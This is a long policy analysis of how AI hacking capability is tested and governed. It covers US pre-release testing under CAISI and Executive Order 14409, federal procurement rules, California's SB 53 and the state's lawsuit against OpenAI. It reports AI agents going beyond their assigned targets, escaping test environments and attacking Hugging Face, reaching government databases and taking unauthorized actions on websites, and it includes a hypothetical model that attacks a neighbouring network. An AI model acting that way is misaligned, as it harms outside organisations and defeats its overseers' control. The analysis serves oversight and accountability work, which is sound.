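Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Just Security argues that restriction can only delay attackers, because other American developers will probably build similar models and Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months. UK AISI's results suggest that the delay can be short. Its May post covering the newer version of Mythos Preview also reported that GPT-5.5 had taken over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic described GPT-5.5 as publicly available in June, although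 the model's filters might have stopped an ordinary user from launching such an attack.

Even a short delay can be valuable if organizations use it to fix their software. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a serious flaw in April, the software's maker issues a fix in May, and a government agency installs it in June. If attackers get an equally good model in July, the delay has protected that agency. Another agency that doesn't install the fix until September is exposed for two months. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly organizations outside the program update their software, which neither the developer nor its partners control.

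Restricted release means fewer people can check the developer's claims. In April, independent researchers could not test whether Mythos Preview was as good at hacking, or as well behaved, as Anthropic claimed. UK AISI's tests largely confirmed the hacking claim but did not address the claim about behavior. Wider release can expose mistakes sooner. By the third day after Fable 5's launch, a report of a weakness in its safeguards had reached the government, and Anthropic fixed it within weeks.

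Outsiders also can't easily check whether a restriction is necessary. A company that declares its model too dangerous to sell gains a reputation for powerful models and responsible conduct, so it has some incentive to exaggerate the danger. UK AISI's results are evidence that Anthropic didn't exaggerate the danger of Mythos Preview, and so are the sales it gave up by holding the model back.

For a government buyer, the access tier matters as much as the model. The public version of Astra blocks exploit creation and may stop in the middle of a task. A security agency that joins Daybreak Blue gets a more capable tool but has to rely more on its own staff to prevent misuse. OpenAI's refusal rates are for Astra with its safeguards in place, while the results on recent flaws came from a configuration with Daybreak Blue access.

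## Government testing before release: CAISI and Executive Order 14409

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how tightly to restrict Mythos Preview and Astra. Government testers can also examine a frontier model before customers get it, but only if the developer provides it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's CAISI does this testing under agreements with developers, the earliest from 2024. A separate scheme for models with strong hacking ability followed in August 2026, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the most important role.

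### What CAISI can test

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remain in force after being renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

xAI joined late. GSA had offered Grok to every federal agency in September 2025, and the Pentagon had agreed to use it on classified systems in February 2026. Both decisions came before CAISI announced any agreement to test xAI's models ahead of release, although it could have tested Grok once the model was on sale. Reflection, which the Pentagon chose for its classified networks in May, is not among the five developers.

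The agreements also cover testing after release and joint research. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and national security experts from across government regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is probably CAISI's main advantage over a developer's own testers. An expert with a security clearance can recognize when a model's answer about a weapon comes close to secret information, which an engineer without a clearance might miss.

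CAISI says its work covers capabilities and risks related to national security, but it did not list particular tests in its announcement. They probably cover hacking and weapons. An office that wants to use a model to summarize disability claims would learn little from such tests or from most developers' capability thresholds.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It uses the results to inform officials and to encourage "voluntary product improvements" by developers. The public has no right to see the results, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

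### What reaches the public

Readers often learn about a CAISI test from the developer whose model was tested. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it reported that CAISI researchers had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That may be a fair summary, but the researchers could have based it on 300 failed attacks or on 30,000, and 30,000 would be much stronger evidence.

DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, illustrates how much more readers can learn when a test's method and scores are published. The AI company Scale developed it in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful or a harmful substance.

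Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Readers can use these scores to compare models, which they can't do with a description like "extraordinarily strong". With 600 questions, chance alone could move a score of 67% by about four percentage points either way, so a reader can be confident that a model scoring 67% knows more of this chemistry than one scoring 50%, but not that it knows more than one scoring 65%.

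Scale also found that models usually answered a question even after recognizing it as dual-use. The researchers expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models did not. A developer could try to fix that specific fault, and someone else could check whether the fix worked.

DualChem is still far from being a release test. It measures whether answers are correct, not whether a beginner could use them in a laboratory. FedScoop also reports no score above which a developer should hold a model back.

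CAISI used to publish reports on how safely particular systems performed, but it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November). Members of Congress began asking why in August. The Associated Press found no public explanation, and it is unclear who made the decision.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the center continued to publish advice in October, issuing ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices cover incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. One step is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Developers may find the practices useful, but agencies can't learn from them how any particular model behaved.

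By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It was also in a weak position. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, is now its acting director. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

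Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to suit the AI industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would have trouble noticing because the center no longer publishes its findings.

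### What the order of 2 June provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set up a new system for testing models before release. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not name CAISI.

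The departments had to create a classified benchmarking process to test how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not on that list. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both, and people have generally read it as both.

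Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. A model that could help design a new pathogen but was poor at exploiting software would not be covered, though CAISI might still examine it under its own agreements.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

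The order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, which may be weeks before public release. Some press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government access for three days would still be within its terms.

The section ends with a limit on itself. Nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

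| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading body | Commerce Department | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Risks | National security in general | Hacking |
| Models | Those of five named developers | Any model a developer submits that passes the threshold |
| Access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Duty to publish results | None known | None |
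| Power to block a release | None known | None |

### A release under the order

The dates below are for an imaginary model called Heron, whose developer takes part in everything the order offers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 August | The developer asks whether Heron, still in training, is a covered frontier model |
| 24 August | The NSA's director decides that it is |
| 1 September | Government testers get access, for the full 30 days |
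| 1 October | The first trusted partners get access |
| 15 October | The developer releases Heron to the public |

Suppose on 20 September the testers watch Heron leave its assigned target and attack a neighbouring network. They can tell the developer, which might fix the fault, postpone the release or decide that its filters are good enough. If the developer retrains the model and delivers a new version on 25 September, the testers have six days to examine the version partners will receive. They could ask for more time, but the order does not entitle them to it.

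Testers would also lose time if the NSA were slow to decide whether a model is covered. The order sets no deadline for that decision, so if the NSA took until 15 September and the developer kept to its dates, the testers would have about two weeks. The order also doesn't specify how long a developer must wait between releasing a model to partners and releasing it to the public, so the gap could be two weeks, as in this example, or two hours.

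Thirty days should be plenty of time to run a set of automated hacking tasks. Watching how an agent behaves over long jobs takes more work, and the field has no standard way of doing it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read through the steps could miss a serious mistake, because the final result can still look correct, as Heron's final report on the assigned target might.

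The review would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, whereas the order's 30-day period concerns access by outsiders. Section 3 does not require a developer to tell the government about a model it uses only internally.

Astra's release shows how tight the schedule can be. The White House arranged to brief companies on the framework on 4 August, and the first outside organizations got Astra 30 days later, on 3 September. A full 30-day review under the new framework was therefore possible only if OpenAI handed the model over on the day of the briefing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". Officials may well have had the model before the briefing under OpenAI's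 agreement with CAISI, but neither side has published the dates or the results.

### The unpublished framework

The departments met their 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed two days later that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments of a model's offensive abilities before its wider release.

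Accounts differ on how much the developers knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. But tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on a draft. The simplest explanation is that these three had seen a draft but not the final text. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, in which case the larger developers would have had a good idea of what to expect. A smaller company without an invitation would have had to decide whether to join without seeing the framework.

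The White House planned to share its criteria for covered models and its testing method only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. That remark suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified, and that classification doesn't fully explain why the public hasn't seen it.

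The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News noted that day that neither the government nor the companies had to release test results, or even say whether a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking for the text. Tim Harper, a specialist there, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these questions. The administration does not appear to have published the framework since.

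Not knowing which developers take part is a practical problem for a buyer. If a system card doesn't mention a review under the order, an official reading it can't tell whether the developer declined one, the model fell below the threshold, or the developer completed the review without disclosing it.

### Testing in America before Britain

UK AISI has usually tested the leading American models before their release and published some of its results. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models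 from UK agency* noted.

A senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release that same month. That is consistent with the policy if US agencies had tested Astra first, which is quite possible because OpenAI had submitted it to them.

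Anthropic had already left UK AISI out once, when it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as a first for the institute's testing of Anthropic's models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had the model. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. That suggests the government had some say in who got access, but it doesn't prove that the government told Anthropic to exclude the institute.

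The American position has some logic. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that federal agencies use, each additional organization that holds the model gives thieves another place to steal it from. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and UK AISI is better funded than its American counterpart. Delaying UK AISI's tests also delays some of the few government results that the public sees. Astra had been on sale for 25 days when UK AISI published its finding that the model often attacked targets outside its assignment, and a later start to testing would have made the wait longer.

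The White House dropped its request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

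The arrangement has held at least once, in November, when UK AISI was among the outside testers of Anthropic's 5.2 models. But the September request shows how much a government can do without legal power, because it left the companies to choose between using an experienced tester and keeping the White House's goodwill.

### Secrecy, speed and who checks the NSA

The best reason to keep tests secret is that developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then no longer proves much. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have tests that models have never seen. A detailed description of a hacking test could also show attackers which kinds of flaw to look for, and the NSA may want to test models on flaws that it could never disclose.

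Politically, the review had to be quick for any order to be signed at all. CBS News reports that Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. A short, voluntary review is also easier for a company to accept, and a few weeks with the best models is much better for testers than no access.

These arguments support hiding the questions, but they give much weaker support for hiding the threshold, the list of models tested or the way officials choose trusted partners. Scale, for example, withheld the questions in DualChem but reported how many there are and how the models scored. An adversary could learn something useful even from a score on the most sensitive hacking tests, but it is hard to see what they would gain from knowing that a review had taken place.

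In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

Suppose the threshold is 60 solved tasks out of 100, and a model that the government badly wants to use solves 62. The director's staff then decide that four of the tasks were too easy and remove them, which puts the model below the threshold. They may be right, but they made that judgement after seeing the score, and without an outside check even they may find it hard to be sure why they made it. Staff could also change the tasks in a way that puts a model from an out-of-favour company above the threshold.

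The NSA has to assess the danger of models that are excellent at hacking, but it might also want to use them, because it collects foreign intelligence partly by getting into computers. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a separate memorandum to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff.

Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Pentagon, and they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody outside government can now tell why one bank or utility gets early access and another does not.

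The proposal would probably catch technical errors, such as a faulty task or a test that one model had already seen. It would be less effective against government pressure, because the centers rely on government sponsors and the department that Liu wants to appoint them includes the NSA. The centers would therefore be only partly independent of the NSA, though they would be independent of OpenAI. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. Time may be the harder problem, because the window is 30 days at most, unless the assessor checks the tests in advance instead of checking each model as it arrives.

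Publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner would take less effort and have fewer drawbacks. It would reveal nothing about the tests, and a rural hospital would at least know how to qualify.

Neither change would address the gaps in a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service lists three: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warns that gathering so much sensitive information about models and software flaws in federal systems creates a target for hackers, which is a fair reason to keep the group of participants small.

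### Whether a result can stop a release or a purchase

Under Executive Order 14409, a test result cannot by itself stop a release, so a developer can ignore a danger that testers report. CAISI's agreements seem to work the same way, since CAISI describes the improvements they lead to as voluntary.

Section 3's bar on mandatory licensing applies only to actions under that section, so the government can still stop a release by other means. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, prompted by the Amazon researchers' report and not by a government evaluation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote of having worked to "approve" the model, a term associated with licensing.

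Officials can also influence developers through requests. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and Anthropic and OpenAI each had good reason to take the request about UK AISI seriously. A company that sells to the government and has seen what happened to Fable 5 may treat a government tester's advice almost as an instruction. These requests follow no published standard, so a developer can't know in advance which result would lead to a request for delay, and the public can't know whether officials overlooked a worse result from a company they preferred.

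Congress could replace these improvised measures with a law. The Congressional Research Service mentions a proposed bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

Section 3 does not forbid an agency to buy a covered frontier model, or one whose developer refused a review. Another part of the order directs Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models "where appropriate", so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Designation as a covered model is therefore not a warning to buyers, and it may make the model easier for an agency to get.

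CAISI's findings could influence a purchase if the specialists who join its tests share the results with colleagues about to sign a contract. CAISI's announcement mentions no procedure for this, and GSA's published accounts of how it judged Grok describe its own tests, not CAISI's. A contracting officer at a civilian agency may also lack the clearance to see an NSA result. That officer can still ask the vendor whether US agencies tested the model, which version they had, and whether its safeguards were on. The vendor can decline to answer unless the agency has made the answer a condition of the contract.

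## What purchasing rules and transparency laws make developers report

Federal purchasing rules direct agencies to test some systems themselves and to ask vendors for certain documents, but no rule requires a developer to share its safety test results with an agency before a sale. California comes closer by requiring the largest developers to publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risks when they release a model.

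The main federal rules are three memoranda by Russell Vought, the director of OMB. M-25-21 covers using AI and M-25-22 covers buying it, and both date from April 2025. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers "unbiased AI".

### Tests by the agency: M-25-21

M-25-21 makes the agency responsible for testing any AI it puts to a high-impact use. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. These include awarding benefits, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and assessing foreign nationals seeking to enter the country. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

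The agency's impact assessment must address whether the model suits the task and summarize the data behind it, including the data used in testing. An agency would probably need the vendor's help with that summary. But the memorandum does not require the developer to have run any particular test, and an agency could complete the assessment without using any refusal rates from the system card.

The assessment goes to a reviewer inside the agency and to the official who accepts the risk, and OMB can ask for proof that the agency followed the required practices. The agency publishes a yearly list of its AI uses, with a short explanation of each waiver and of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact. Vought does not require agencies to publish the assessments or any test scores.

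Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. An agency that cannot do so must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver or the use is an exempt pilot. This penalty applies to the agency, so a developer that refuses to share its results may lose a customer but does not break the memorandum's rules.

All three memoranda exempt national security systems, based on the system rather than the department that owns it. Under federal law, these include systems that handle classified information, direct military forces or form part of a weapon, but not unclassified systems for routine administration, such as payroll. A Pentagon office that uses ChatGPT for personnel paperwork might therefore have to follow the memoranda, while a unit that uses Grok inside Maven to plan strikes would not. Even where M-25-21 applies to the Pentagon, the department doesn't have to publish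 a list of its AI uses. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the rules on high-impact uses altogether.

### Terms of the contract: M-25-22

Of the three memoranda, M-25-22 is the most useful to an agency that wants to know how a developer tests. Vought writes that contracts must "detail the examination, testing, and validation procedures of the vendor" and must not stop the agency from sharing the vendor's methods or results internally. The contract therefore has to describe the tests but not their results. For example, if it states only that the vendor has the model summarize 500 long files before each update, the agency still has to ask how many summaries were wrong.

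The vendor may also run an evaluation for an agency. The agency must then watch the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or repeat, "if practicable". Such results would be more useful to a benefits office than most of a system card, because they would come from the kind of work that office does.

Vought encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before they install a new version of a model, and to return to the old version if the new one fails. In xAI's tests, attackers hijacked Grok 4.20 far more often than Grok 4. With such a clause, an agency using Grok could have refused the update if the contract set a minimum score on the agency's own hijacking test.

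The memorandum has no specific penalty for a vendor that won't describe its tests. The contracting officer can reject the offer, but can also decide that getting more information is impracticable and proceed without it. The rules don't cover ordinary software with a minor AI feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

The contract rules apply to solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. GSA announced its 42-cent Grok offer on 25 September, so the rules probably don't cover it. They would apply if GSA later used an option to extend the contract.

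### Documents from the vendor: M-26-04

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to find out whether a model qualifies. For every purchase of a language model, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

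- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

This makes the system card a standard part of a federal purchase. If the rule had existed in July 2025, an agency buying Grok 4 would have had to ask xAI for a card and would have learned that the company had not published one. But the agency only has to request the card. Vought notes that cards often include risks and evaluation scores but sets no minimum contents, so a two-page card with no results on weapons, hacking or refusals could meet the request.

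An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the vendor's bias tests, scores for honesty and accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and any controls a reseller has added. A bias test might use paired prompts on political topics. xAI reported such a test for Grok 4 but not for Grok 4.20, which came out after the memorandum, so an agency considering the newer model had good grounds to ask for the result.

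These extra requests should focus on truthfulness and neutrality, a scope that easily covers a test of how often a model lies but not a test of whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. An agency that wants the latter kind of result would do better to ask for it under M-25-22 or make it a criterion for choosing between bids. Vought lets agencies use vendors' disclosures more broadly in judging offers if the solicitation includes the relevant criteria.

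The memorandum also advises agencies to make the disclosure terms material to eligibility and payment. The agency can then end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The violation has to concern truthfulness or neutrality, but the memorandum sets no threshold score for either, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about Grok 4's average bias score of 0.36.

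Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of a larger software product. Vought accepts that what information they can get in those cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He also tells agencies to avoid, where they can, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds).

The rules cover new solicitations and orders after 11 December 2025. Agencies should add the terms to older contracts where practicable, before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

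### GSA's contract clause

GSA has written a standard clause for its own purchases of language models. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when the language model is a material feature of the product and will handle government data. GSA issued it before formal rulemaking, after taking in some public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

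Most of the clause concerns data. Vendors cannot train their models on government data without permission, and must keep it apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. They must report a security incident that may affect the data within 72 hours, then give daily updates until they resolve it. They must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. MeriTalk's account of the clause lists no duty to hand over safety test results.

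A few terms do concern the model's behaviour. The government must have a reasonable way to oversee the system and intervene. If the system works in several steps, such as searching files and then drafting an answer, it must provide a summary of the steps it recorded. If a model missed two unfit trucks, an officer could use the summary to see which reports it had opened.

GSA weakened the clause's terms on bias as it revised them. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, earlier versions built on the "unbiased AI principles", but under the final one contractors need only make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. A vendor could argue that it had made such efforts even if its model got one answer in ten wrong. The first draft, from March 2026, also banned foreign AI components. GSA dropped that ban after industry criticism, but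 contractors must still disclose any changes made to a model to satisfy a foreign government.

The clause may be most useful when an agency buys a developer's model through a reseller. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns contractors that they may be responsible for meeting the terms even when they don't control the model. A reseller in that position has a strong reason to require the developer, in their contract, to report incidents and changes to the model.

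The clause applies only to GSA's contracting, so it does not cover contracts that the Pentagon negotiates for itself. GSA can add it to existing contracts, such as the Grok offer, but this does not happen automatically.

### The Corvid purchase under these rules

A known fault could still reach a government customer. In an invented example, the developer of a model called Corvid publishes a failure rate of 1%, but the government version lacks the checker that had reduced the rate from 8%.

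Under M-26-04, the agency would request the system card and receive the 1% figure. The optional list covers controls that a reseller adds, but not ones it leaves out, so even a careful buyer might not learn that the checker is missing. Under M-25-22, the contract would describe how the vendor tests its summaries. That might prompt someone to ask for the results and check whether they came from the version on sale.

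If Corvid's summaries were a principal basis for deciding disability appeals, M-25-21 would require the agency to test Corvid before using it for them. In the example, though, the office started with a short pilot, so the agency had to follow the minimum practices only where practicable. The rules give officials several chances to find the fault, but none requires the developer to volunteer the 8% figure.

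### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to large developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

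A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every covered developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
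- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else it did to follow its own safety framework

A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition would not cover Corvid's missing evidence or a chatbot that praised Hitler.

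Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. xAI wrote its framework of 30 December 2025 to meet this requirement. The law requires the framework to cover how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the developer chooses where to set them. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

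xAI's reports for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 look late, because both cards carry dates after the models' launches. This doesn't prove that the company broke the law. It may have published the required information elsewhere, or it may have considered Grok 4.20 too similar to an earlier model to need a new report.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore usually see that something was removed, but can't tell whether it was instructions for making a weapon or a poor evaluation score.

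California's government gets some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group, which would have revenue just over $500 million.

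### Models supplied only to government

SB 53 probably applies to a model that a developer supplies only to a government. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. An agency is a third party in the ordinary sense, and the definition does not require a public release. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so lending it to CAISI for voluntary testing would not trigger a report.

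Several other provisions weaken this coverage. A government version needs its own report only if it is a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and the law does not define "substantially". Removing a filter would probably not be enough. Training a model to refuse less often, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, might be. (Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, before the law took effect, so only later versions could be affected.)

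The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract forbids a company from revealing that a model exists, the company has a good argument that it need not publish a report on that model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer might not have to assess what could go wrong when the military lawfully uses a model in combat.

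Enforcing the law against a secret deployment would be difficult in any case. The attorney general can compare a public model's launch date with the date of its model card, but no one without access to a classified network can do this for a model deployed there.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over how it tests models before release. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The suit followed an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta opened in September.

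Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about how carefully it ran those tests. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither that report nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

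SB 53 might not have suited Bonta's case against OpenAI. It sets capped fines for missing reports, false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow a company's own framework. Bonta has also asked for an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press reports.

It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it is debatable whether the attack fits that description.

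The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. His office alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA reports that the office also counts at least 80 incidents and alleges that agents got into government databases holding sensitive health information.

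According to Bonta's office, OpenAI had promised strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI has acknowledged that before the attack it did not monitor every training or test run that used tools, which gives some support to the claim about oversight. Whether the promise was misleading will depend on its exact words and which tests it covered.

On foreseeability, Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that the company understood the general danger, but not that it knew about the flaw in this environment. If warnings become evidence of fault, developers may publish fewer of them. But a company that stayed silent about a danger it knew of might face a claim that it had deceived the public.

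OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic's disclosure in October that Claude had also taken unauthorized actions on other organizations' websites gives this some support, but OpenAI could still have handled a common problem badly. The company also pointed to the technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned, and its stronger safeguards.

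The state still complains of secrecy. Its complaint describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI may have been open about the Hugging Face incident and much less so about the 79 or more others.

OpenAI has also argued that releasing AI broadly makes it safer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat-belt rules and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for wide use without stopping people from driving, the Los Angeles Times reports. The argument reasonably supports selling a model that has passed its tests, but Bonta's case concerns what happened during testing.

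No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, it could reveal internal records of OpenAI's testing that neither SB 53 nor the federal purchasing rules would require the company to publish.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers tell regulators more than SB 53 requires them to tell the public. Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a confidential model report by the time they put the model on the European market. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and document the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. The public may get only a summary of the report.

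A confidential report can include details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, but a ministry that wants to buy the model has no automatic right to read the report. The AI Act also excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the code of practice may be of little use for a version built for an army.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks. They must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

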